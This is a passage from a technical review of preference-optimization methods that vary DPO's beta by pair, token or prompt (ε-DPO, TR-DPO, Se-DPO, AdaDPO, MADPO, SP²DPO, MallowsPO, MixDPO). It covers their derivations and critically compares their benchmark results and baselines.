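Training two extra models for every step would be impractical, so ε-DPO estimates them with a formula from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Dividing beta by a number $\lambda$ multiplies the exponent in the optimal model, $r/\beta$, by $\lambda$. The optimal model for $\beta/\lambda$ is therefore a blend of two models that are already available:

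$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\; \pi_\beta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

A $\lambda$ below 1 moves back towards the reference model, and a $\lambda$ above 1 moves beyond the trained one. Normalising this blend is as impractical as computing $Z(x)$, so Liu and colleagues blend the models one token at a time instead. They do this with logits, the scores that a model computes for every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. With $f_\theta$ for the current model's logits and $f_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, ε-DPO uses

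| Beta | Estimated logits |
|---|---|
| $\beta^-$ | $(1+\varepsilon)f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$ |
| $\beta^+$ | $(1-\varepsilon)f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$ |

DPO already runs both models on every pair, so the estimates need no further model runs. The order of the three separations then determines the pair's beta:

- If $z(\beta^-) > z(\beta) > z(\beta^+)$, the pair uses $\beta^-$.
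- If $z(\beta^-) < z(\beta) < z(\beta^+)$, the pair uses $\beta^+$.
- Otherwise the pair keeps $\beta$.

Lee and colleagues describe this as checking whether a different training temperature would make the model more confident about the preference. After each update, the batch's average beta becomes the base beta for the next step. The choice for each pair depends on that pair alone, so splitting a batch into micro-batches doesn't change it.

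### One pair worked through

The pair used earlier to illustrate the DPO loss has a log-ratio margin $h$ of 3. Its separation is −4 under the reference model and −1 under the trained one.

Blending whole responses gives a separation of $-4 + 3\lambda$. Blending token by token can give a different answer, as the last column shows for one possible case:

| Beta | $\lambda$ | Separation, whole responses | Separation, token by token |
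|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0990 | 1.01 | −0.97 | −1.01 |
| 0.1000 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1010 | 0.99 | −1.03 | −0.99 |

In the whole-response column, the lower beta separates the responses better. This happens for every pair with a positive $h$, because the separation is the reference model's value plus $\lambda h$. With the exact blend, the test would therefore depend only on the sign of $h$. It would lower beta if training has moved the model towards the label and raise it if training has moved the model away.

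Token-by-token blending gives a different result because the probabilities at each position must sum to one again. For a small ε, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$ changes the separation by about ε times

$$h - (K_w - K_l)$$

Here $K_w$ is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, summed over every position in the chosen response, and $K_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The last column assumes $K_w$ is 5 and $K_l$ is 1. The expression is then −1, so the pair gets a beta of 0.1010 instead of 0.0990.

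Everything the test measures beyond the sign of $h$ therefore comes from an approximation. The approximated part also depends on length, since longer responses have more positions to add up. Lee and colleagues print four examples from Anthropic HH, selected for their extreme margins. Beta goes up in the two where the chosen response is longer and down in the two where the rejected response is longer. One pair gets a higher beta despite an implicit reward margin of 30.4, and another gets a lower beta despite a margin of −12.0. Four examples can't establish a pattern, but it would be easy to compare ε-DPO's beta adjustments with response length across a whole dataset.

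The formula is also consistent with the same paper's broader result that pairs with small margins tend to get a higher beta, which is the opposite of β-DPO's rule.

### The assumption of a near-optimal model

The blending formula holds for a model that is optimal for its beta. ε-DPO applies it at every step, treating the current model as the best available estimate of that optimum. In effect, it checks what would happen if the model had moved 1% further or 1% less far from the reference in the same direction.

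This is a poor estimate early in training. At the first step the two models are identical, so all three separations are equal and beta stays the same. A few steps later, the direction of movement reflects only a few batches and may be a poor predictor of where training would end. Lee and colleagues saw signs of this when they evaluated models five times during a run. Larger values of ε tended to give lower AlpacaEval 2 scores at the beginning. They suspected that the early model was too far from the optimum for the estimate to be stable.

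More training doesn't fully solve the problem. A pair with one label has an infinite target margin, so the DPO loss has no finite optimum. The base beta also keeps changing, so the current model has been trained with many betas.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on models that had finished training. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a T5-Large model on Reddit TL;DR with a beta of 0.1. They then compared blends equivalent to betas between 0.01 and 0.2 with models retrained at those values. A PaLM 2 model judged summaries for 1,000 prompts, and the blends generally performed much like the retrained models. Both indicated that a beta below 0.1 would have been better. This supports using blends to tune a static beta without retraining, although generating text from a blend requires running two models. It supports ε-DPO less strongly, because that method relies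 on how one pair's log-probabilities respond to a 1% change in beta partway through training.

### Small adjustments that add up

With an ε of 0.01, the highest and lowest betas in a batch differ by only 2%, which barely changes how strongly one pair influences the model relative to another. The base beta can change much more, because each step starts from the previous step's average.

If 60% of the pairs in every batch get the lower beta, 30% get the higher one and the rest stay the same, the base beta falls by about 0.3% per step. One pass through 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 470 steps, so a base beta of 0.01 would drop to about 0.0025. If every pair got the lower beta at every step, the base beta would fall by a factor of about 100 over the same pass.

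ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as a schedule that changes beta for all pairs together. Lee and colleagues credit their results to control at the level of single pairs, but they don't report a run that would separate the two effects. Such a run would record the base beta at each step of ε-DPO and then repeat the training with that value for every pair. If the scores matched, the differences between pairs would have contributed little.

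Lee and colleagues also found that a larger ε made the KL divergence and the AlpacaEval 2 score rise faster during the run. That would be consistent with a base beta that falls faster. They didn't vary the starting beta in these experiments, so a lower fixed value might have had a similar effect.

### ε-DPO's benchmark results

The main test started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the SimPO paper's training setup. The table includes Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which a language model judges the answers. All figures are win rates in per cent:

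| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

ε-DPO beat DPO by 6.1 points on the length-controlled measure and had the highest Arena-Hard score, while both versions of TR-DPO had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, ε-DPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 26.8% to 35.6%. On Arena-Hard the gain was only 0.9 points, and SimPO scored 3.8 points higher than ε-DPO.

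Lee and colleagues ran ε-DPO themselves but copied the results for the competing methods. The DPO figures come from the SimPO paper, and the β-DPO and TR-DPO figures come from the papers that introduced those methods. Differences in software or evaluation could therefore account for part of the gaps between ε-DPO and the other methods.

The ε-DPO search covered four learning rates and three values of ε, and every run started at a beta of 0.01, which the SimPO paper had found best for DPO. The DPO baseline therefore had a tuned beta. A new DPO sweep in the same code that included lower betas would still have been a better comparison, because ε-DPO can move beta below its starting value.

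### Moving the reference model instead of beta

TR-DPO, from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024), keeps beta fixed but updates the other part of the KL penalty, the reference model, to follow the model being trained. A hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the current model every $\tau$ steps. A soft update blends the two models' parameters after every step, with weight $\alpha$ on the current model. The Llama runs used $\tau = 32$ and $\alpha = 0.8$.

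A hard update resets every pair's log-ratio margin to zero, so the saturation factor returns to one half and pairs that had almost stopped contributing do so at full strength again. Gorbatovski and colleagues hope this helps the model escape a common failure in which both responses become less likely and other text becomes more likely. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences and one preference pair, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair, while TR-DPO moved it away from them.

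Resetting the reference also removes the fixed limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. If every phase of training reached its optimum, each would multiply the model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and after $k$ phases the result would be the optimum for a static beta of $\beta/k$. Real phases end long before the optimum, but the calculation shows why TR-DPO should be compared with lower static betas.

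On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TR-DPO's length-controlled win rates were about 3 points above DPO's, with a standard error of 0.8 points on each score. The gain was larger for an 8B Llama 3 base model with basic fine-tuning, where TR-DPO scored 27.7% and DPO 18.2%. The DPO scores again come from the SimPO paper. In the later joint sweep of beta and learning rate, which has the same first two authors as the TR-DPO paper, ordinary DPO reached 26.8% on a Llama 3.1 8B base model. The starting models differ, but tuning a static beta may achieve most of TR-DPO's gain on the base model.

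### Quality at equal KL divergence

A model may have a higher win rate only because it has moved further from its starting point. Both groups therefore compared quality at equal KL divergence from the original model, but reached opposite conclusions about TR-DPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH with DPO and TR-DPO at several betas. GPT-4 then scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The two methods scored about the same when the trained model stayed close to the original. As divergence grew, DPO's answers got worse sooner, and TR-DPO's scores peaked higher. For example, TR-DPO with a beta of 0.03 moved about as far from the original model as DPO with a beta of 0.01, but scored clearly better.

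Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on part of the same dataset at betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with the reward model PairRM as the judge. TR-DPO moved further from the original model than DPO or ε-DPO, and it didn't match ε-DPO's win rate at equal divergence. ε-DPO also reached a higher best win rate than DPO. However, testing only four betas leaves large gaps in DPO's curve, and ε-DPO's base beta drifts and can pass through the values in between.

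Part of the disagreement may come from the settings. Lee and colleagues used hard updates every 128 steps. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests on Anthropic HH, that interval gave no advantage, with TR-DPO winning 39.8% of comparisons against DPO and losing 40.0%. At an interval of 512 steps, it won 41.8% and lost 34.2%. The settings can't explain the poor result for soft updates, because Lee and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.6, one of the best values in the earlier tests. The different judges and prompts may matter more for that result.

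### Varying beta by token

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) vary beta within each response in *Se-DPO*. They argue that a few tokens, such as a wrong date in an otherwise good paragraph, often decide which answer is better, while DPO weights every token's log-ratio equally. Se-DPO multiplies each token's log-ratio by $\beta c_t$, where the credit $c_t$ averages 1 over the response. Setting every credit to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

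A neural network with 16 hidden units calculates each token's credit from the size of its implicit reward, which is beta times the token's log-ratio, and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. Uncertainty matters because log-ratios are noisier where many tokens are plausible. The network trains alongside the language model after a warm-up in which all credits are 1. Credits change considerably during training. In one run, only about a third of the tokens that ranked in the top fifth by credit early on were still there at the end.

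Zhao and colleagues describe a high credit $c_t$ as a weaker KL penalty, with a token-level beta of $\beta/c_t$. With that beta, their derivation would give a loss that multiplies the token's log-ratio by $\beta/c_t$, but their loss multiplies it by $\beta c_t$. An important token therefore gets a higher beta in the sense used for the DPO loss.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pairs ranked by the reward model ArmoRM, Se-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.2% to 47.4% and the Arena-Hard score from 36.2% to 43.3%. Freezing the credits at the end of the warm-up gave much smaller gains, so updating them during training seems important. But the score on MT-Bench, where a judge gives answers to 80 multi-turn questions a score out of 10, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. When PairRM ranked the pairs, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.4, with particularly low scores in reasoning,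 coding and mathematics.

Se-DPO used a beta of 0.01 in these runs. Zhao and colleagues took the DPO settings from an earlier paper on another token-level method and didn't sweep beta for DPO themselves. The 9.2-point gain is therefore an improvement over one DPO configuration, and a better-tuned static beta might reduce it.

### Separate betas for the chosen and rejected responses

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) has the best-controlled comparison of these methods. It starts from the observation that DPO's gradient with respect to probability is larger for the less probable response. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the gradient for the chosen response is one-fifth as large. The two gradients are equal with respect to log-probability, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so whether DPO is unbalanced depends on the choice of scale.

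AdaDPO keeps the usual beta for the rejected response and gives the chosen one its own value:

$$\beta_w = \beta \cdot \min\left(2,\; \exp\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference model, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are their lengths in tokens. The cap of 2 prevents instability. The two betas start equal, and $\beta_w$ rises as the model learns to favour the chosen response.

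Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and training has lowered the chosen one's log-probability by 100 and the rejected one's by 300. With a beta of 0.01, DPO's implicit reward margin is 2. AdaDPO doubles the beta on the chosen response, which reduces the margin to 1 and gives the pair a larger gradient weight. As a result, AdaDPO pushes the chosen response up 4.5 times as hard as DPO does and the rejected one down 2.3 times as hard. This could counter the tendency of both probabilities to fall. However, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels between the two responses, so the loss no longer corresponds exactly to the KL-penalised objective.

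Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with both methods at four learning rates and four betas from 0.005 to 0.1. The table gives each method's best win rates in per cent:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.4 | 44.5 | 42.9 |
| AdaDPO | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.5 |

At matched settings, AdaDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in 13 of 16 comparisons and a higher raw win rate in 9. It beat the best DPO run by 1.9 points on length-controlled win rate, while DPO did slightly better on Arena-Hard. AdaDPO also adds a setting, the cap. In a separate test at a beta of 0.01, raising the cap from 2 to 2.5 lowered the length-controlled win rate by 3.7 points, about twice AdaDPO's advantage over the best DPO run.

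The tuned DPO run scored 46.4%, the same as ε-DPO and only 1 point below Se-DPO. The evaluations weren't identical, since the starting model scored 28.5% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 26.0% in Lee and colleagues' table, and different reward models may have ranked the training pairs. Measured from those starting scores, tuned DPO gained 17.9 points, ε-DPO gained 20.4, and the DPO result that Lee and colleagues copied gained 14.3. A stronger DPO baseline could therefore account for more than half of ε-DPO's 6.1-point advantage over that copied result.

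## Setting beta pair by pair from outside judgements

ε-DPO, Se-DPO and AdaDPO take their signal from the model in training, so the signal drifts as that model learns and carries its errors. The alternative is to judge every pair once, before training starts, and keep the judgement fixed. A reward model can do this, or a panel of large language models. The extra stage adds cost, and any mistake the outside judge makes stays in place for the whole run.

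### MADPO's weights

Rho accepts Wu and colleagues' conclusion that close pairs need a low beta and obvious pairs a high one. Rho's method, MADPO, is meant to get the same effect with a single beta by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight.

The first step is to train a reward model on the preference data. Its scores give every pair an explicit margin $m$. A coefficient $c$ then sets how much to amplify or damp a pair with a margin of that size:

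$$c(m) = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(m-\tau)}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ separates close pairs from obvious ones, and $\lambda$ sets how abruptly $c$ changes around it. The coefficient is close to $c_{\max}$ for near-ties, exactly 1 at the threshold, and approaches $c_{\min}$, which lies between 0 and 1, for very large margins. The weight on the pair's DPO loss is

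$$w(m)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma\big(c(|m|)\,m\big)}{\sigma(m)} & \text{if } m>-\tau\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } m\le-\tau\end{cases}$$

Suppose the reward model is right and many raters judge a close pair. A share $\sigma(m)$ of them choose the better response. Multiplying that share by $w(m)$ gives a pull of $\sigma(cm)$ towards the better response, and the same calculation for the other raters gives a pull of $\sigma(-cm)$ away from it. The two pulls balance when $\beta h = cm$, and ordinary DPO would reach the same $h$ with a beta of $\beta/c$.

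The table shows close pairs for a $c_{\max}$ of 4, a $c_{\min}$ of 0, a $\lambda$ of 1 and a threshold of 5:

| Size of explicit margin | $c$ | Target $\beta h$ | Weight if the reward model agrees with the label | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | 3.8 | 1.34 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 3.48 | 7.0 | 1.13 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 8.5 | 1.05 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 7.6 | 1.02 | 0.03 |

The targets don't preserve the order of the preferences. A pair with a margin of 3 ends up further apart than one with a margin of 4, and much further apart than one at the threshold, whose target is 5.

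The last two columns matter more in practice, because most pairs have only one label. Rho describes MADPO as amplifying hard pairs, but when the reward model scores the chosen response higher, the weight can never reach 2, and at these settings it peaks at about 1.4. When the reward model scores the rejected response higher, the weight can fall by a factor of more than 200. On single-label data, MADPO's "amplification" therefore mostly removes close pairs whose labels conflict with the reward model's scores. This may well help, given how badly Deng and colleagues' model did on TL;DR pairs with strongly negative explicit margins. But Rho criticises β-DPO for discarding pairs, and a weight of 0.004 nearly discards them too.

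### The cap undoes most of the damping

Rho's central proposition states that $\beta h = cm$ holds for every pair. The proof uses the ratio formula for both labels, which is valid only below the threshold. For an obvious pair, the opposite label has a margin of $-\tau$ or lower, so the second line of the definition caps its weight at 1. The two pulls then balance when

$$\sigma(cm)\,\sigma(-\beta h)=\sigma(-m)\,\sigma(\beta h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta h^*=\log\frac{\sigma(cm)}{\sigma(-m)}$$

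With an explicit margin of 7, a threshold of 5 and a coefficient of 0.2, the claimed target is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 0.091% of raters pick the worse response, and their labels keep a weight of 1. The weight on the other labels falls to 0.80, so the total weight is 0.802 for the better response and 0.00091 for the worse one. These balance at a margin of 6.78, just below the undamped target of 7. The claimed target is equivalent to multiplying this pair's beta by five, but the actual weights are equivalent to raising it by 3%.

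Other settings don't help much. Since $c$ can't be negative, $\sigma(cm)$ is at least one half, so damping never lowers the target by more than log 2, or 0.69. An obvious pair therefore keeps at least half its weight, whereas Rho writes that a $c_{\min}$ near zero makes the model ignore such pairs almost entirely. The proof of a second proposition, which covers the obvious pairs, does use the capped weight. It correctly shows that a smaller $c$ gives a smaller target, but not how small the change is.

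Without the cap, the target would be 1.4 as claimed, but each opposite label would need a weight of 217. Rho introduced the cap to prevent such large weights. In a stress test, Rho reversed the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large explicit margins, and turned off gradient clipping, which normally limits the size of updates. The uncapped version's gradients grew by orders of magnitude, while the capped version's stayed close to those of ordinary DPO. The cap stabilises training by removing large weights, but those weights would have damped the target.

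It also fails to suppress the most blatant labelling errors. At the settings in the table, a label that conflicts with the reward model's scores by 3 has almost no influence, but one that conflicts by 7 keeps its full DPO weight.

Rho also proves an upper bound on how much errors in the reward model can change the loss. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows relative to the number of reward-model parameters, but another part doesn't shrink with more data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate weights, even on a large dataset.

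### MADPO's results on TL;DR

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 Reddit TL;DR pairs using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. It saw each comparison twice with the order reversed, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The results are net win rates, meaning wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, so zero is a tie. The ranges cover sampling temperatures from 0 to 1:

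| MADPO compared with | Net win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| IPO | +64.8 to +68.0 |
| DPO | +30.9 to +35.0 |
| β-DPO | +2.2 to +11.3 |

Each net win rate has a standard error of at most 3.2 points, so the advantage over DPO is far too large to be due to chance, but the smallest advantage over β-DPO could easily be due to chance.

The DPO baseline may have been weak in this set-up, though. MADPO beat DPO by more than 30 points and β-DPO by much less, so β-DPO probably beat DPO by a wide margin too, but in other groups' comparisons it gained at most a few points. Rho tuned beta for every method, but only over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used one learning rate throughout. That grid also suits IPO poorly, because IPO's best beta in Gorbatovski and colleagues' joint sweep was always well below DPO's.

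An ablation separates the two halves of MADPO by measuring net win rates against the model before preference training:

| Training method | Net win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42.0 to 44.9 |
| Damping of obvious pairs only | 48.3 to 52.4 |
| Changed weights on close pairs only | 80.0 to 83.0 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the close pairs, which is expected if damping barely changes the targets. At temperatures of 0.25 and above, full MADPO tied with the version that changes only the close pairs. At temperature 0, full MADPO won by 5.2 points, which Rho takes as evidence that damping is necessary. That margin is less than two standard errors if the judge declared few ties, and it appeared at only one of the five temperatures compared.

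Rho could test whether amplification is the cause by running ordinary DPO without the close pairs that the reward model ranks opposite to their labels. If that matched MADPO, the adaptive coefficient would have added little. However, the reward model was trained on the same pairs it later scored, so it may have memorised some wrong labels and given those pairs positive margins, in which case the filter would not remove them.

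MADPO doesn't remove the need to tune beta either. With beta fixed at 0.1, the net win rate against the untrained model rose from about 39 to 58.7 points as $c_{\max}$ went from 2 to 6, the largest value tested. Even 58.7 is more than 20 points below the result for tuned settings in the ablation. A larger $c$ has the same effect on a close pair's target as a smaller beta, so the trend may partly mean that a beta of 0.1 was too high for this model. Rho doesn't claim that MADPO is better in general, and notes that the evidence covers one model family and one task.

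### Ratings from a panel of language models

A reward model compresses everything about a pair into a difference between two scores. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, instead have language models describe the difference, and they put a separate beta directly into the DPO loss for each pair. Their panel consists of Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For every pair, each model gives three answers:

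- the main kind of difference, chosen from safety, factuality, instruction-following, reasoning, helpfulness and style
- the magnitude of the difference, from 0 to 1
- its confidence that the difference is real and that the label points the right way, also from 0 to 1

The product of magnitude and confidence is the effective gap $g$, which sets the pair's beta:

$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\,g_i$$

The kind of difference guides the ratings, because the instructions rank safety first and style last, but it isn't an input to the formula. It also lets people check afterwards which kinds of pair received a high beta.

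In one UltraFeedback prompt, a user asks where to find a turkey vulture to ride. The chosen answer warns against it, while the rejected one recommends wildlife reserves and zoos. Qwen-Max rated the magnitude 0.90 and the confidence 0.95, which gave a gap of 0.855 and a beta of 0.26. In another prompt, the user asks for a picture of a dog. Both answers explain that the model can't show images and suggest a search engine, and the panel's combined beta was 0.059.

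Ratings change with the wording of the instructions, so He and colleagues wrote three versions. One tells raters to be cautious about doubtful labels, one tells them to judge how much a model could learn from the pair, and one emphasizes direct comparison. By default, they take each rater's median gap across the three versions, then average the three raters' betas. This requires nine ratings per pair, or about 540,000 for the 59,960 pairs, but developers can inspect the results before training and reuse them for any number of models.

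Multiplying the two scores also loses information. A small difference that the panel is sure about (0.2 × 1) and a large one that it doubts (1 × 0.2) both get a beta of 0.084. The first might be a subtle lesson worth learning and the second a labelling error. He and colleagues collect the two scores separately to tell such cases apart, but multiplying them removes the distinction before training.

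### SP²DPO against a tuned static beta

He and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. They tuned DPO over betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. As a control, they also gave each pair a random beta between 0.03 and 0.3. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Random betas | Best static beta | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best configuration |
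|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68 | – | 32.57 | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

SP²DPO's best configuration beat the best static beta on two of the four models, by 1.07 points on Gemma and 0.10 on Qwen. It lost by 1.34 points on Mistral and 0.61 on Llama.

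This even split overstates SP²DPO's performance relative to DPO. SP²DPO's score is the best of 9 to 16 combinations of raters and instructions, depending on the model, while DPO's is the best of three betas. He et al. also chose both winners using the same benchmark on which they report results. If every configuration were equally good and scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of 16 would beat the best of three by about 0.7 points on average. Of the 54 SP²DPO configurations, only 9 beat the best static beta, 8 on Gemma and 1 on Qwen.

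Averaging over every configuration avoids the problem of picking winners:

| Model | Static beta, mean of 3 (%) | SP²DPO, mean of all configurations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.8 | 41.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 32.7 |

SP²DPO did slightly better than a static beta on the two smaller models and clearly worse on the two larger ones. On Llama, 14 of its 16 configurations scored below the worst static beta.

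Gemma is the only model on which SP²DPO won by more than a tenth of a point, and that result has another weakness. He and colleagues state that all methods used the same batch settings, but in their training details they list twice as much gradient accumulation for SP²DPO as for DPO on this model. Each SP²DPO update would then average over twice as many pairs, and the run would have half as many updates.

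The main intended benefit of SP²DPO in practice is that it makes a separate beta sweep for each model unnecessary. The natural comparison is therefore between SP²DPO's default and DPO's usual default of 0.1, both untuned. SP²DPO scored 0.4 points higher on Gemma, and DPO scored 0.6 points higher on both Qwen and Llama. The choice of raters and instructions can also matter as much as the choice of beta. On Mistral, ratings from Gemini led to a win rate of 31.2% with the instructions that stress comparison and 21.0% with the cautious ones. The worst static beta on the same model gave 31.1%.

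The random betas, used as a control, test whether varying beta helps regardless of what the pairs contain, and apparently it doesn't. They average 0.165, and on Gemma and Llama they did worse than static betas of both 0.1 and 0.3. Default SP²DPO scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than the random betas on the three models tested, so the ratings probably carry useful information. On Llama and Gemma, that information roughly offset the harm from varying beta at random but didn't produce a gain over a static value.

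The control is inexact because the panel's betas may not be spread evenly between 0.03 and 0.3. Shuffling the panel's betas among the pairs would keep their distribution and test only whether each pair has the right one. A fuller DPO sweep would also include values below 0.1, since SP²DPO can go down to 0.03 and Gorbatovski and colleagues' best static betas on UltraFeedback were even lower.

### Scaling beta by disagreement

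Neither a reward model nor SP²DPO's panel measures how much people disagree. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, build this into the loss, using a model of rankings that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. Each prompt $x$ has a dispersion $\phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means that almost everyone ranks the answers the same way, and a value of 1 means that all rankings are equally common. In the version closest to DPO, the loss for a pair is

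$$-\log\sigma\big(-2\log\phi(x)\,\beta h\big)$$

Beta is multiplied by $-2\log\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the dispersion for prompt $x$. This factor is 1.39 at a dispersion of 0.5 and 0.21 at 0.9, so contested prompts, which have higher dispersion, get a lower beta. DPO's derivation still holds because every pair with the same prompt has the same factor.

A lower beta weakens the early updates on contested prompts, but it doesn't make their target margins smaller than under DPO. In MallowsPO's preference model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in rank times the same factor that scales beta, so the factor cancels at the optimum. Suppose two responses are one rank apart and beta is 0.1. If the factor is 2 for a factual question and 0.5 for a matter of taste, DPO's target margins are 20 and 5, while MallowsPO's are both 10. MallowsPO therefore ends up moving the trained model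 further on the contested prompt than DPO would.

Chen and colleagues estimate the dispersion values from the starting model's uncertainty about each next token in the two responses, not from people's judgements, and rescale the factors to average 1. In their examples, "How do you get over a fear?" is rated as more contested than a question about the capital of Kentucky, which looks sensible. But a model can be uncertain because a question has many good answers, because the same answer can be phrased in many ways, or because the model doesn't know the answer.

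On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MallowsPO had a length-controlled win rate of 43.10%, compared with 42.55% for DPO. The improvement is only about half a point, but Chen and colleagues tuned both beta and the learning rate for each method, so the DPO baseline is better tuned than in most of these comparisons. MallowsPO's average over ten random seeds was also higher. The same factor raised SimPO's win rate from 50.04% to 51.89%.

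Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat the strength of a preference as something unknown that varies from one comparison to the next. They don't assign a beta to any pair. Instead, all pairs share one probability distribution over beta, and the loss averages the predicted probability over it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

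Training adjusts the distribution of beta along with the language model, starting from an average of about 0.1. The idea comes from the mixed logit model, which economists use to describe choices by people who differ in how sensitive they are to price or quality.

The averaging changes how much each pair influences training. Suppose beta is 0.03 or 0.3 with equal probability. A pair with a log-ratio margin of −30 then has about one-eighth as much influence under MixDPO as under DPO at the average beta of 0.165, because a weak preference could explain the contradictory label. A pair with a margin of +30 has about three times as much influence under MixDPO. MixDPO therefore limits the influence of labels that the model contradicts, much as Dr. DPO does, without any outside judgement of the individual pair.

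Imai and colleagues compared two families of distributions with DPO at a beta of 0.1. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of its own starting model, so 50% means no improvement. PRISM and Community Alignment are datasets that deliberately collect preferences from people with different backgrounds and values. The table gives raw win rates in per cent:

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
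|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

MixDPO's headline gain of 11.2 points on PRISM is over DPO, which had barely improved the model there. On Community Alignment, DPO made Pythia clearly worse than its starting point, and MixDPO only reduced the damage. The gamma version of MixDPO also scored 11 and 17 points below DPO on Anthropic HH, so its advantage depends heavily on the dataset.

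The log-normal version of MixDPO matched or beat DPO in all six comparisons, by between 0.1 and 8.5 points. But its average beta can change during training, while DPO's beta stayed at an untuned 0.1. Running DPO at each MixDPO run's final average beta would show how much of the gain comes from modelling different strengths of preference and how much from a better overall beta.

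## Whether beta should rise or fall on hard pairs

The adaptive methods differ on whether to raise or lower beta on a hard pair, partly because they measure hardness differently. A pair may count as hard because it has a small margin in the model being trained, a small gap according to an outside judge, or a prompt on which human or model judgments are uncertain.

MM-DPO, from *MM-RLHF* (2025), trains models that handle images as well as text and sets beta from a reward model's margin. UNM-DPO, from *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, divides each pair's implicit reward margin by a noise scale that a small network learns for the prompt, so a noise scale of 2 has the same effect as halving beta.

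| Method | Signal | Beta on hard pairs | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Batch's average implicit reward margin | Lower | Learn boldly from close pairs, cautiously from obvious ones |
| SP²DPO | Size of the gap times confidence, rated by language models | Lower | Enforce clear, important differences more strongly |
| MM-DPO | Reward model's margin | Lower | Give priority to pairs with reliable labels |
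| MallowsPO | Estimated disagreement about the prompt | Lower | People agree more on some prompts than on others |
| UNM-DPO | Learned noise scale of the prompt | Lower | Soften the loss where preferences are uncertain |
| ε-DPO | Whether a slightly different beta would separate the responses better | Mostly higher | Strengthen the gradient on confusing pairs |
| DualLoop-DPO | Entropy of the batch | Higher | Enforce larger margins on ambiguous prompts |

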